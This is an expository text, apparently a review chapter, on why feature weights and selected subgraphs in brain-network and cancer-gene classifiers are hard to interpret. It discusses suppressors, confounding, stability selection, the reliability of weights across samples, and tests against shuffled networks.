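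It is less clear how often suppressors mislead researchers in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied to the 2013 paper with a more realistic test. They took recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels, which kept the natural correlations in the noise. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels containing it. Channels without the signal seldom ranked among the ten most important, and the classifiers produced false positives only when the signal was weak. Testing the channels one at a time also produced some false positives.

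Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes indicate where the signal is, although it is hard to know whether they do in a given study. The false positives appeared when the signal was weak, which makes the result less reassuring for brain networks in psychiatry. In the children with autism studied by Lanciano and colleagues, the differences in individual edges were close to zero, which resembles that condition.

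### Confounding and consequences of the disease

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects an edge and is also linked to the diagnosis. Head movement and heartbeat can make connections between brain regions look stronger than they are, as Giubergia and colleagues note. If patients move more than healthy volunteers, the edges that movement strengthens will predict the diagnosis. They will also predict it in new patients who move just as much, so high accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule out confounding. Scanners can cause the same problem in data pooled from several hospitals. If one hospital contributed mostly patients and its scanner produced stronger correlations in some regions, the classifier could identify patients by identifying the scanner.

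Unlike a suppressor, a confounded edge is associated with the label in the data, so it passes the test of statistical association and *a* = Σ*w* will highlight it. Importance scores do not distinguish confounded edges from suppressors. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about watermarks in images. A high score may mean that the classifier uses the watermark as a shortcut to the label, or only that the watermark is a nuisance. In graph data, a confounded structure can become a spurious subgraph, and some researchers design training methods to avoid it.

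A dispute about childhood maltreatment shows how these problems combine. Price and colleagues used machine learning to ask whether brain structure distinguishes young adults with a history of maltreatment, and they interpreted the model's weights as evidence of altered brain regions. But the model's inputs also included socioeconomic status, mental health symptoms, age, gender and scanner site. Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) object in *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models* that the known links between maltreatment, poverty and mental illness probably account for much of the accuracy. A brain region might also have a large weight merely because it cancels noise in another variable. They ask for a model that uses only brain variables and whose results hold across scanner sites, ages and genders. Testing across sites matters because brain measurements can contain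 traces of the scanner.

Researchers can also adjust for confounders before training. Giubergia and colleagues removed the linear effects of age, gender, IQ and inattention from every edge because their two groups differed on all four. This only works for measured factors, and it can remove too much. If the same brain difference contributes to both inattention and dyslexia, adjusting for inattention removes part of the difference the researchers were looking for.

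A predictive edge can also be an effect of the disease, and effects are often easier to measure than causes. The paper that introduced LIME illustrates the method with a model that diagnoses flu, for which LIME highlights sneezing and headache. Those symptoms are reasonable evidence of flu, but stopping the sneezing doesn't cure it. Few people would make this mistake about sneezing, because they know how flu works, but they have no comparable knowledge of an unfamiliar brain connection. Haufe and colleagues warn against using counterfactual explanations to choose treatments, because the smallest change that reverses a classifier's decision may involve only symptoms and suppressors.

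### The smallest set and the full set

Suppose an inherited mutation increases the activity of a gene that makes a tumour spread. The spreading tumour releases a protein into the blood, and the protein causes fatigue. The protein's normal level also rises with age, but age has no effect on whether the tumour spreads.

A classifier that predicts spread needs three of these features. Gene activity is a direct cause of spread, and the protein is a direct effect. Age is a suppressor because it helps distinguish a protein level that is high for the patient's age from one that is normal in an older person. Together, the three features form the outcome's Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others useless for prediction. In a causal graph, this set consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a classifier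 has all three features, adding the mutation or the patient's fatigue cannot improve its predictions.

The full set of relevant features includes every feature that carries information about the outcome, alone or in combination with others, which here means all five. The smallest set is ideal for a cheap and accurate test, but it is a poor list of candidate mechanisms because it leaves out the mutation, which starts the process, and keeps age, which plays no part in it. Scientists can't tell from either set which features are causes, but they would do better to start their search with the full set, even though it contains more false leads to check.

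The smallest set is not always unique. In the earlier example, it could contain either D or E, the two genes that are active in exactly the same patients. If two genes are only nearly interchangeable, chance differences between samples can decide which one a sparse method keeps, so the selection may change with new data. Tests that remove one feature at a time and retrain the classifier make both D and E look irrelevant, because removing either gene does not reduce accuracy while the other is available.

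### Which causal conclusions are possible?

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions each type of model allows. An encoding model predicts brain activity from an experimental condition, and a brain feature is relevant if it varies with the condition. A decoding model, such as a network-based classifier, predicts the condition from all the brain features together, and a feature is relevant if leaving it out increases the lowest achievable error.

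The conclusions also depend on whether researchers measure the brain after a stimulus, such as a sound, or before a response, such as a hand movement. They can assign stimuli at random, which rules out a common cause of the stimulus and the brain activity, but they cannot assign responses this way.

A decoding model alone supports no causal conclusion about any particular feature, whether the experiment studies a stimulus or a response. A relevant feature may be a suppressor, and an irrelevant one may be a real effect that the classifier doesn't need. For example, if a sound activates one region, which then activates a second, the first region already contains all the information that the second has about the sound. An encoding model supports some causal conclusions. With a randomised stimulus, the relevant features are effects of the stimulus and the others are not. With a response, irrelevant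 features are not causes, but relevant ones may or may not be. Using both models on the same data gives the following rules.

| The feature is relevant to | Stimulus, then brain measurement | Brain measurement, then response |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | It is an effect of the stimulus | It may be a cause of the response |
| Encoding only | It is an indirect effect | It is not a direct cause |
| Decoding only | It is not an effect, but provides context | It is not a cause, but provides context |
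| Neither | It is not an effect and provides no context | It is not a cause and provides no context |

Weichwald and colleagues call what suppressors contribute "context". They object to calling such features confounds, because a suppressor can carry information about the brain even though it is unrelated to the condition. In the two-edge example, we can infer from the role of *X*₂ that it either influences *X*₁ or shares a cause with it.

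Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to electrical brain recordings from 17 men who rested or planned a reaching movement, as a screen instructed. They studied the strength of one type of brain rhythm in six sources. It varied with the instruction in all six, so all were effects of the instruction. Only two, in areas concerned with movement and vision, were relevant to decoding. The other four were therefore indirect effects, and at least one of the two relevant sources had to be a direct effect.

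The rules assume that the tests correctly identify which features are independent of the condition. In practice, researchers have to treat a failure to find an association as evidence that there is none, though a larger sample might reveal one. The rules also assume that causal influences never cancel exactly. Exact duplicates such as D and E break the rules too, because D would be relevant only to encoding and so would appear not to be a direct cause.

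A diagnosis fits neither column of the table, because nobody assigns autism at random and the brain scan usually takes place years after the condition began. The negative conclusions still hold under the same assumptions. An edge not associated with the diagnosis is neither a cause nor an effect of it, and an edge relevant only to encoding has no direct causal link with it. An edge relevant to both models could be a cause, an effect, or a result of something else that also influences the diagnosis, and comparing the two models does not show which.

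## Is the same subgraph selected again with new data or new training?

A selected subgraph is an estimate from one group of patients, and another group might give a different one. Stability is the degree to which a method selects the same structure again. Repeating a study with new patients shows whether the selection depended on who was in the sample. Retraining a neural network on the same patients shows whether the selection depended on the random numbers used to start training. Many brain-imaging studies have only one group of patients, but one study of schizophrenia had two and listed the selected edges for both.

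### A classifier that selects regions as well as edges

*Network Classification with Applications to Brain Connectomics* (Arroyo-Relión, Kessler and colleagues, 2017) analyses two datasets. COBRE, a public dataset, has 54 patients and 70 healthy people, all scanned with identical settings. The University of Michigan dataset has 39 patients and 40 healthy people, and pools five experiments conducted over seven years. An atlas divides each brain into 264 regions, which form 34,716 pairs (COBRE lacks one region). Each edge's value is the correlation between two regions' signals, converted to a rank.

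The classifier multiplies each edge value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training looks for the weights that minimise a loss plus a penalty. For a person with label *Y* (+1 for patients, −1 for healthy people) and score *s*, the logistic loss is log(1 + e<sup>−*Ys*</sup>). A patient with a score of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and a patient with a score of −3 adds about 3.05, so confident mistakes cost the most. The penalty is

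$$\lambda\left(\sum_{i}\lVert B_{(i)}\rVert_2+\rho\sum_{i,j}|B_{ij}|\right),$$

where *B<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the edge between regions *i* and *j*, and *B*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the list of weights of all edges at region *i*. The first term takes the square root of the sum of squared weights at each region. The second adds up the sizes of the individual weights. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and ρ sets the relative strength of the second term.

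The square root makes the classifier drop whole regions. Suppose an edge's weight rises from zero to 0.1. If neither of its regions has any other edge in the classifier, the first term rises by 0.1 for each region, or 0.2 in total. If each region already has edges that contribute 3, each region's contribution rises only to √9.01 ≈ 3.0017, and the total increase is about 0.003. The second term rises by 0.2ρ in both cases. The first edge at a region therefore has to improve the fit much more than later ones, and a region whose edges do not improve the fit enough keeps weights of exactly zero. The second term removes single edges at the regions that remain. It is also needed to drop regions, because each edge belongs to two regions, and values of ρ below 1 removed no regions in these data.

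Arroyo-Relión and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the selected regions very probably all belong to the true set, meaning the regions with nonzero weights in the best classifier of this type. One condition is that edges outside the true set must not be too easy to reconstruct from edges inside it. This may well fail in practice because brain signals are often highly correlated. Even the true set could include suppressors.

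In cross-validation, which holds out a tenth of the people at a time for testing, the classifier was right for 92.7% of people in COBRE and 85.9% in the Michigan data. It was right for 73.5% when trained on COBRE and tested on Michigan, and for 78.3% when trained on Michigan and tested on COBRE, though the researchers refit its threshold on the new data in both tests. Always guessing the larger group would be right for 51% in Michigan and 56% in COBRE, so each classifier had learned something about patients that holds in both datasets.

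The selected subgraphs were much less alike. For each dataset, Arroyo-Relión and colleagues took the sparsest classifier whose accuracy was within one standard error of the best. In COBRE it used 549 edges, about 1.6% of the total, and dropped 46 regions. In the Michigan data it used 11,748 edges, about a third, and dropped none. Depending on the dataset, a researcher might conclude that schizophrenia affects a small part of the network or a large part. Accuracy does not show which conclusion is right, because a support vector machine (another linear classifier) that used every edge did slightly better on both datasets, at 93.5% and 89.8%.

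### Stability selection

To find the edges most worth reporting, Arroyo-Relión and colleagues used their own version of stability selection, a procedure that Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in *Stability Selection* (2008).

1. Split the participants at random into two halves and train the classifier on each half separately.
2. Record which edges have nonzero weights in each of the two classifiers.
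3. Repeat this with many new random splits. An edge's estimated selection probability is the share of all these classifiers in which it has a nonzero weight.
4. Keep the edges whose selection probability exceeds a threshold τ.

The original procedure comes with a limit on errors. If the classifier selects *q* of *p* edges on average from half the data, then

$$\text{expected number of falsely selected edges}\;\le\;\frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,p}.$$

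For example, if the classifier selects 200 of COBRE's 34,453 edges on average, a threshold of 0.9 limits the expected number of false selections to 1.5, and a threshold of 0.6 limits it to 5.8. The formula assumes that the classifier does no worse than random guessing and that it is equally likely to select any irrelevant edge. In their talk *Variable selection with error control*, Samworth and Shah (2017) call the second assumption very strong. It is implausible for brain networks, where some irrelevant edges are highly correlated with relevant ones.

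Their 2011 paper of the same title introduced the split into two complementary halves and removed both assumptions, but it also changed what counts as an error. The limit now applies to selected edges that have a low probability of being selected from half the data. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) gives the usual cut-off for "low" as *q*/*p*, which is 0.6% in the example. Shah and Samworth argue that even a precise definition of "signal" and "noise" variables does not help in understanding the procedure. Under their definition of an error, an edge that reflects head movement is not an error if the classifier selects it from nearly every half.

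Arroyo-Relión and colleagues list the 15 edges with the highest selection probabilities in each dataset, and the two lists have no edges in common. They calculate that the expected number of errors among the 15 is at most 6.1 for COBRE and 9.7 for Michigan. The real numbers may be much smaller, but a limit of 9.7 does not rule out that most of the Michigan edges are errors.

Both lists contain the most stable edges in their own dataset, so this result shows how much the meaning of "stable" depends on where the new data come from. Random halves of COBRE contain different people but share a scanner, a recruitment procedure and an image-processing method, so stability selection simulates repeating the study at the same hospital.

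Stability selection can also miss edges that matter. If two edges are nearly interchangeable, like genes D and E in the tumour example, each may be selected with a probability of about 0.5 and fall below a threshold of 0.6, although every classifier includes one or the other. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that the procedure succeeds only if it ranks the features well. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) deals with a different effect of correlation, the selection of irrelevant features that resemble relevant ones. It adds random noise of varying strength to the features before each round of training. Its limit on errors still depends on how often the method selects a feature from half the data, so it also fails to detect confounders.

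### Do the two lists agree about brain systems?

Arroyo-Relión and colleagues see clear commonalities between the datasets at the level of brain systems. The atlas groups its regions into 14 systems. In each list, six of the 15 edges have at least one end in the default mode network, a system that is especially active when people rest and let their minds wander. Earlier studies had linked this network to schizophrenia.

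But the default mode network is the largest system in this atlas, with 58 of the 264 regions, and about 39% of all possible edges have at least one end in it. A random list of 15 edges would contain about six such edges. The lists also share four regions, but random choices of the same numbers of regions would share two or three. Neither overlap is convincing evidence that the two datasets point to the same part of the brain.

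A larger overlap would still support only the vague claim that the default mode network is involved, without showing which connections change or in which direction. The default mode edges in the two lists connect that network to a variety of other systems, and their weights differ in sign. A positive weight means that a stronger connection counts towards a diagnosis of schizophrenia. In COBRE, three of the six edges have positive weights and three have negative weights, while in the Michigan data two are positive and four are negative. Arroyo-Relión and colleagues also note that studies have implicated this network in other psychiatric disorders, possibly as a general marker of mental illness. They find it encouraging that the COBRE results match an earlier analysis that used a different atlas, but that analysis used the same dataset, so any peculiarity of the COBRE patients would affect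 both.

There is good reason to compare whole systems, because a disorder might disturb the same system in every patient through different connections. Comparing individual edges would miss this pattern. To show it, researchers would need to find more selected edges in the system than its size alone predicts, in both datasets.

Arroyo-Relión and colleagues suggest that the two samples may really differ, since patients with the same psychiatric diagnosis vary widely, or that each analysis may have missed edges that matter. With so few patients, missed edges seem likely to explain much of the difference, and larger studies of brain networks support this.

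### How reliable are the weights of brain edges?

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, drew 400 unrelated people from a large study of healthy young adults, divided them into two groups of 200, and trained the same type of model on each group. The models predicted scores for intelligence and general cognitive performance from 70,500 edges. They measured the agreement between the two sets of weights with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Because they standardised the weights first, the ICC equals the ordinary correlation, with 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated this for 100 random divisions.

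The predictions correlated with people's actual scores at up to about 0.3, but the weights agreed poorly from one group of people to another. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.01 and 0.04 for the lasso, a sparse linear model of the kind that selects a subgraph. It was 0.11 to 0.15 for ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Random variation in training did not cause this, since refitting either model to the same people gave an ICC above 0.99. Testing edges one at a time for statistical significance did not help, because most groups of 200 had no significant edge.

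Tian and Zalesky found that earlier studies had reported much better agreement because they usually compared the weights of models trained in different rounds of cross-validation, where the training data are mostly the same. In tenfold cross-validation on 200 people, each model learns from 180, and any two models have 160 people in common. Measured this way, the ICC for ridge regression rose above 0.98.

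Sample size makes a large difference to the reliability of only some measures of importance. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) used scans of 5,260 children to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. They split the children into two halves from different research sites. They also applied the conversion of Haufe and colleagues, which replaces each edge's weight with the covariance between that edge and the model's output. The table compares the ridge regression results for cognition.

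| Comparison | Source | Raw weights (ICC) | Converted weights (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training sets from the same 200 people | Tian and Zalesky | Above 0.98 | – |
| Two separate groups of 200 | Tian and Zalesky | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.18 to 0.36 |
| Two separate groups of about 2,630 | Chen and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.68 |

With another model, kernel ridge regression, the converted weights reached an ICC of 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. Chen and colleagues also found that weights tended to be more reliable for outcomes that a model predicted more accurately. With thousands of participants, the converted weights can therefore give a reproducible map of which edges are *associated* with a prediction. The raw weights, which determine how the model combines the edges, remained unreliable even at this sample size.

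Two importance maps can have a high ICC and still give considerably different subgraphs, because the ICC is calculated over all the edges, most of which nobody would report. If the importance values were normally distributed, two maps with an ICC of 0.75 would share only about a third of their top 1% of edges.

Tian and Zalesky warn that their results may not apply to models of a diagnosis, which may be easier to predict than intelligence. Their results for sex suggest that easier prediction may not help much. The models predicted sex far more accurately than intelligence, but the ICC of the ridge weights was still only 0.34 with 200 people in each group. Half of the Michigan schizophrenia sample is about 40 people.

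Coarser maps of the brain improve reliability but reduce accuracy. When Tian and Zalesky reduced the number of nodes from 300 to 15, the ICC for cognition rose from below 0.1 to above 0.3, while predictions became 9% to 45% less accurate. Choosing the number of nodes to maximise accuracy may therefore make the explanation less reproducible. Chen and colleagues doubt that this trade-off is universal, because they found no clear relationship between accuracy and reliability across types of model.

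Another proposal is to add synthetic brain networks to the training data. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* describes a neural network that generates them. Feature weights varied less with its synthetic data than with data from a rival method. But the comparison used repeated cross-validation, where training sets overlap, and synthetic networks modelled on existing participants cannot show what a new group's networks would look like.

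Explanations for individual patients face a further problem because people resemble one another. In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict scores on two cognitive tests in a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. For each person, they removed the edges of seven large brain networks, one network at a time, and ranked the networks by how much the prediction changed. Two rankings from alternate images in the same scan correlated at 0.95. For 74 people who returned for further scans, typically about two years apart, the correlation fell to about 0.61.

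Bhat and colleagues then compared each person's first scan with later scans of someone else. The rankings still correlated at about 0.47, compared with 0.61 for scans of the same person, so most of the apparent stability came from a pattern that the whole group shared. Some of the drop between visits may reflect real changes in ageing brains. The model also explained only 5% to 9% of the variation in test scores, and a better one might reveal more individual differences. Even so, the correlation of 0.61 looks like much weaker evidence of a personal biomarker after this comparison.

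### Retraining on the same patients

Neural networks often give different weights each time they are trained on the same data, whereas linear models such as the lasso and ridge regression give nearly the same ones. This is because neural network training starts from random weights and can end in many solutions that predict equally well. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, demonstrated this with a small simulated gene network in which two internal nodes carried the same information. Across repeated training runs, the two nodes' importance scores had a correlation of −0.79, so when one was high the other tended to be low, although neither node mattered more in the simulation. Randomly switching off nodes during training (dropout) forced the network to use both and made their scores rise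 and fall together.

*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) examined P-NET, a prominent model that uses genetic data from 1,013 patients to predict whether prostate cancer has spread. Its internal nodes stand for 9,229 genes and 3,073 biological pathways, and its connections follow a pathway database. After training, each node receives an importance score. The published scores came from one training run with one set of random starting weights.

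Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times with different starting weights. All the retrained networks predicted about equally well. Many nodes had scores similar to the published ones, but a considerable number did not. In two of the six layers, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. For another model, DTox, correlations between the scores from different training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. Of 25 models of this type that the researchers reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly.

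In *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022) found that averaging over many training runs removed the effect of a network's random starting weights but not the effect of its design. They trained neural networks of two designs to recognise 82 types of normal and cancerous tissue from gene activity, and both designs were right about 97% of the time. At first, the 100 most important genes varied greatly between equally accurate networks. After averaging, most of the explanation methods gave lists for the simpler design that overlapped by more than 90%, but the averaged lists for the two designs had no genes in common.

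### Importance that comes from the wiring

In P-NET, node scores may reflect the structure of the network instead of the cancer data, even when they agree across training runs. A node that receives information from many genes has more chances to get a high score. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used two checks to measure this bias.

In the first check, the researchers replaced the patients' data with artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly. Since all inputs were equally informative, any difference in importance between the nodes had to come from the network's wiring. The differences were clear and reproducible across 50 training runs. In the second check, the researchers kept the real data but shuffled the outcomes among the patients. The networks could no longer predict outcomes for new patients (AUC close to 0.5). Yet the importance scores were reproducible and about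 as large as in the original analysis, and they correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the real outcomes.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny then subtracted the scores for shuffled outcomes from the real ones. The androgen receptor gene *AR*, which has a well-known role in prostate cancer, remained important, as did *MDM4*, which P-NET's developers had tested in experiments. The score for *TP53*, a gene with many functions and many connections, fell below zero. To check the correction, the researchers trained P-NET on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers from another dataset. The scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and −0.02 to 0.47 afterwards, so much of what had looked like shared biology of metastasis came from the network structure that the models had in common.

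The correction can also remove too much. A gene may have many connections in a database because it matters in many cancers. A negative score for *TP53* therefore means only that the wiring largely accounts for the gene's high P-NET score, not that the gene plays no part in metastasis. The correction does not test whether the biological wiring is more useful than randomised pathways.

### What instability rules out, and what stability leaves open

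If equally accurate classifiers select different subgraphs, none of them alone can show that its subgraph is the mechanism. A researcher who favors one subgraph would have to explain why its edges are more credible than those from another sample or training run. This problem affects the two schizophrenia lists and any P-NET ranking that changes with the starting weights.

Selected edges can be relevant even when the selection is unstable. Several edges may belong to the same mechanism and carry overlapping information, so that selection finds a different part of it in each sample. Instability also does not undermine the claim about the classifier, because the COBRE classifier depends on its 549 edges whether or not another classifier would.

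Stability, for its part, is compatible with being wrong every time. Chen and colleagues express this by splitting the error of an importance map into two parts, much as Shmueli does for predictions:

$$E\,\lVert f_S-f_G\rVert^2=\lVert \bar f-f_G\rVert^2+E\,\lVert f_S-\bar f\rVert^2 .$$

Here *f<sub>S</sub>* is the map from one sample, *f̄* is the average map over all possible samples, and *f<sub>G</sub>* is the correct map. The first term on the right is bias, and the last term measures instability. The bias stays the same however well the maps from different samples agree, so a reliable map is necessary for a small error but not sufficient. The shuffled P-NET outcomes are an extreme case because they gave reproducible scores that contained no information about the disease.

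A confounded edge can be selected more consistently than a causal one. Suppose one edge contributes to a disorder and is 0.2 standard deviations stronger in patients. Another is 0.5 standard deviations stronger, but only because patients move more in the scanner. A simple method selects an edge if its average is higher in patients by more than three standard errors. With 100 patients and 100 healthy people in each half of the data, it will select the movement edge about 70% of the time and the causal edge about 6% of the time. Stability selection with a threshold of 0.6 will therefore keep the movement edge and discard the causal one. With 1,000 people in each group, the method will select the causal edge about 93% of the time and the movement edge almost every time.

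Data from a second hospital are a better test than more data from the first, because they can reveal edges that reflect one hospital's scanner or way of recruiting patients. But if the patients in both schizophrenia datasets moved more than the healthy volunteers, or took similar medication, a classifier trained on one dataset could work on the other just by detecting the effects of movement or medication.

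## Does the biological network matter, or would a random one do as well?

In breast cancer, as in schizophrenia, classifiers trained on different groups of patients selected features that had little in common. Some cancer researchers proposed selecting groups of genes whose proteins interact, instead of individual genes. Cancer may disrupt the same process through different genes in different patients, so a group might be easier to find again than any single gene in it. A group of interacting genes also looks more like a mechanism than a list of unrelated genes does, but this means little if the interactions made no difference to the classifier's success. Researchers can check whether they did by running the same method on a null network, a randomised copy that keeps properties such as the original's density but not its biological information.

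### Growing a subnetwork from one gene

Chuang, Lee and colleagues (2007) described the best-known method of this kind in *Network-based classification of breast cancer metastasis*. The method is a greedy search over a network of 11,203 proteins and 57,228 interactions, in which each protein and its gene are treated as one node.

1. Start with one gene, the seed. Every gene in the network serves as a seed once.
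2. Consider each gene linked to the current set. For every patient, average the activity of the set and the candidate gene.
3. Sort these averages into a few ranges and calculate the mutual information between a patient's range and the patient's outcome.
4. Add the candidate that raises the mutual information most. Repeat from step 2 until no candidate raises it.
5. Discard subnetworks that fail tests of statistical significance and rank the others by mutual information. The average activity of each one becomes a single feature for the classifier.

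Averaging helps because it reduces noise. Suppose four genes are each half a standard deviation more active in tumours that spread, and their noise is independent. One of these genes alone has an AUC of 0.64, and the average of all four has an AUC of 0.76. The result is the same for any four such genes, whether or not their proteins interact.

UC San Diego's press release *Will Breast Cancer Spread?* (2007) reports that the subnetworks predicted metastasis with roughly 72% accuracy, about 9% better than two existing sets of around 70 marker genes. The university also promised more reproducible markers and "new mechanistic insights". The search found 149 subnetworks with 618 genes in one group of patients, and 243 subnetworks with 906 genes in another. The gene for P53 was central to several subnetworks, although its own activity did not distinguish the patients. Trey Ideker, the senior researcher,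 said the method could find crucial genes that conventional analyses missed.

P53 matters in breast cancer, but the search could also put a gene that doesn't at the center of a subgraph. Each added gene has to raise the mutual information, but the seed doesn't have to be informative. A seed with many recorded interactions also gives the search more candidates, so it is more likely to end up surrounded by predictive genes.

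### Six groups of patients and 25 shuffled networks

Staiger, Cadot and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Evaluation of Network and Pathway-Based Classifiers for Outcome Prediction*, tested the promised gains on 920 breast cancer patients in six groups. They trained each classifier on one group and tested it on another, which gave 30 training and test pairs. They compared these classifiers with one that ranked single genes by how much their activity differed between patients with good and poor outcomes. Both kinds usually used the nearest-mean rule, which assigns a patient to the outcome whose average profile is closer.

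Staiger and colleagues tried three network or pathway methods, and none beat the single-gene classifier. The method of Chuang and colleagues did significantly worse when it used one large interaction database. Staiger and colleagues then checked whether something had put the networks at a disadvantage by fixing the number of features, restricting the single-gene classifier to genes in the databases, pooling several groups for training, and studying only tumours with oestrogen receptors, which are more alike. Predictions improved for these tumours, but the networks still had no advantage.

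When Staiger and colleagues compared lists of equal length, the single genes were about as stable as the genes in the subnetworks. The subnetworks had at first seemed more reproducible, but 50 subnetworks contain far more than 50 genes, and longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of 618 and 906 genes from a network of 11,203 would share about 50 genes, while two random lists of 70 would usually share none.

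They also made 25 randomised versions of each network by shuffling the names of the genes. This kept the shape of the network, but the position with 40 interactions, for example, now belonged to a different protein with different partners. They repeated the whole procedure on each version, including the search for subnetworks. Most shuffled networks predicted about as well as the real one, though some did much worse and others much better.

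Chuang and colleagues had made a similar comparison and found that their real network was better. Staiger and colleagues think the results differ partly because the two studies tested their classifiers differently. The earlier study found subnetworks in one group of patients, then used a second group to rank them again and decide how many to keep, so the second group was not a fully independent test.

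A year later, Staiger, Cadot and colleagues (2013), in *Current composite-feature classification methods do not outperform simple single-genes classifiers*, pooled twelve studies with about 1,600 patients and added more methods. Again, shuffling the networks made no difference to accuracy, so the earlier result was probably not just due to small samples.

### Why almost any group of genes predicts survival

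A shuffled network can work well if predictive genes are common enough to turn up everywhere in it. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) showed how common they are in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They tested three gene expression signatures (sets of genes whose combined activity serves as a marker) with no apparent connection to cancer. The signatures came from studies of laughter after a meal, the position of skin cells on the body, and the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three were significantly associated with survival in data on 295 patients.

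They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the signatures did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

In the same patients, 26% of individual genes were associated with survival at the 5% significance level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This helps explain the results for shuffled networks. In the network of Chuang and colleagues, a gene has about ten partners on average. If we assign ten partners at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is associated with survival, so the greedy search can find a useful next gene almost anywhere. If only 1% of genes were associated, the chance would be about 10%, and a correct map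 of the interactions could be much more valuable.

Venet and colleagues traced most of the predictive information to proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. They built an index of proliferation from healthy tissue, using the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA. In the tumours, 58% of all genes were correlated with this index. After the researchers adjusted for the index, most published signatures lost nearly all their association with survival. Removing known cell-division genes from a signature didn't remove the information about proliferation, because so many other genes carry it too.

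A subnetwork can thus be named after a biological process, such as "wound healing", yet predict survival mainly because it measures how fast the tumour is growing. Venet and colleagues stress that they have not shown that proliferation drives the disease. As with inattention in the dyslexia study, adjusting for proliferation can also remove too much, because a gene may make tumours more dangerous by speeding up cell division.

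### Mutations in melanoma and lung cancer

A real network did beat shuffled ones in *NetNorM* (Le Morvan, Zinovyev and Vert, 2017), which used mutations to predict survival in 3,278 patients with eight types of cancer. Most mutated genes are mutated in only a few patients, so two tumours may have hardly any mutated genes in common. A network can help by showing that different mutations affect neighbouring genes, and *NetNorM* used it this way.

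The NetNorM method gives every patient the same number of mutations, *k*. If a tumour has fewer than *k*, the method marks additional genes as mutated, choosing those with the most mutated neighbours. If a tumour has more than *k*, it deletes the mutations in the genes with the fewest links. With *k* = 100, for example, a tumour with 80 mutations gains 20 artificial ones, and a tumour with 130 loses 30.

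They measured accuracy with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who dies first. Guessing gives 0.5. With their main network, NetNorM clearly improved predictions for two of the eight cancers, raising the median index from 0.48 to 0.61 for melanoma and from 0.56 to 0.62 for lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. They repeated the analysis for these two cancers using ten networks with shuffled gene names. The real network was significantly better than all ten for melanoma and better than eight of the ten for lung adenocarcinoma.

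This is good evidence that the network helped, though not necessarily through its particular interactions. Shuffling the names changes both each gene's partners and its number of links, and NetNorM uses the number of links directly when it deletes mutations. Well-known cancer genes are studied more, so they have more recorded interactions. The real network may therefore have helped just by making NetNorM keep mutations in those genes. A randomised network that gave every gene new partners but the same number of links would test this explanation.

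In the lung cancer model, 9 of the 21 genes selected most often were ones to which NetNorM had mainly added artificial mutations. A mutation in such a gene in NetNorM's output usually means that the gene's neighbours are mutated and that the tumour has few mutations overall. Almost half of the list therefore can't be read as mutated genes that affect survival.

### A network made from the outcomes

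Allahyar, Ubels and de Ridder (2019), in *A data-driven interactome of synergistic genes improves network-based cancer outcome prediction*, found no existing biological network that improved on a sparse linear model using all the genes. They therefore built their own network, SyNet, directly from gene activity and patient outcomes. Their data covered 4,129 breast cancer patients from 14 studies.

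They examined all 69 million pairs of genes. For genes *i* and *j*, they calculated a synergy score,

$$S_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\max(A_i,A_j)},$$

where *A<sub>i</sub>* and *A<sub>j</sub>* are the AUCs of the two genes separately and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the AUC of the pair. If the genes have AUCs of 0.60 and 0.58 alone and 0.66 together, the score is 1.10. The final ranking of pairs combined synergy with the average AUC of the two genes and the strength of their correlation. The 50,000 best pairs became the edges of SyNet.

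Allahyar and colleagues built their network, SyNet, and trained the classifier without data from the test study. Predictions were more accurate and more consistent with SyNet than without a network. When they connected the same genes at random, keeping each gene's number of links, accuracy fell substantially. This is a stricter test than shuffling gene names, because neither the choice of genes nor their numbers of links can explain the difference. The pairings in SyNet therefore contain information about outcomes that carries over to new studies.

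SyNet is nevertheless weaker evidence of mechanism than a protein network would be if it passed the same test. Scientists usually identify protein interactions without using data on patient survival, so it would be informative if those interactions improved survival predictions. SyNet links two genes because they helped to predict survival in the training data. The test shows that the selected links remain useful for prediction beyond those data, but it adds no independent knowledge of how the genes work.

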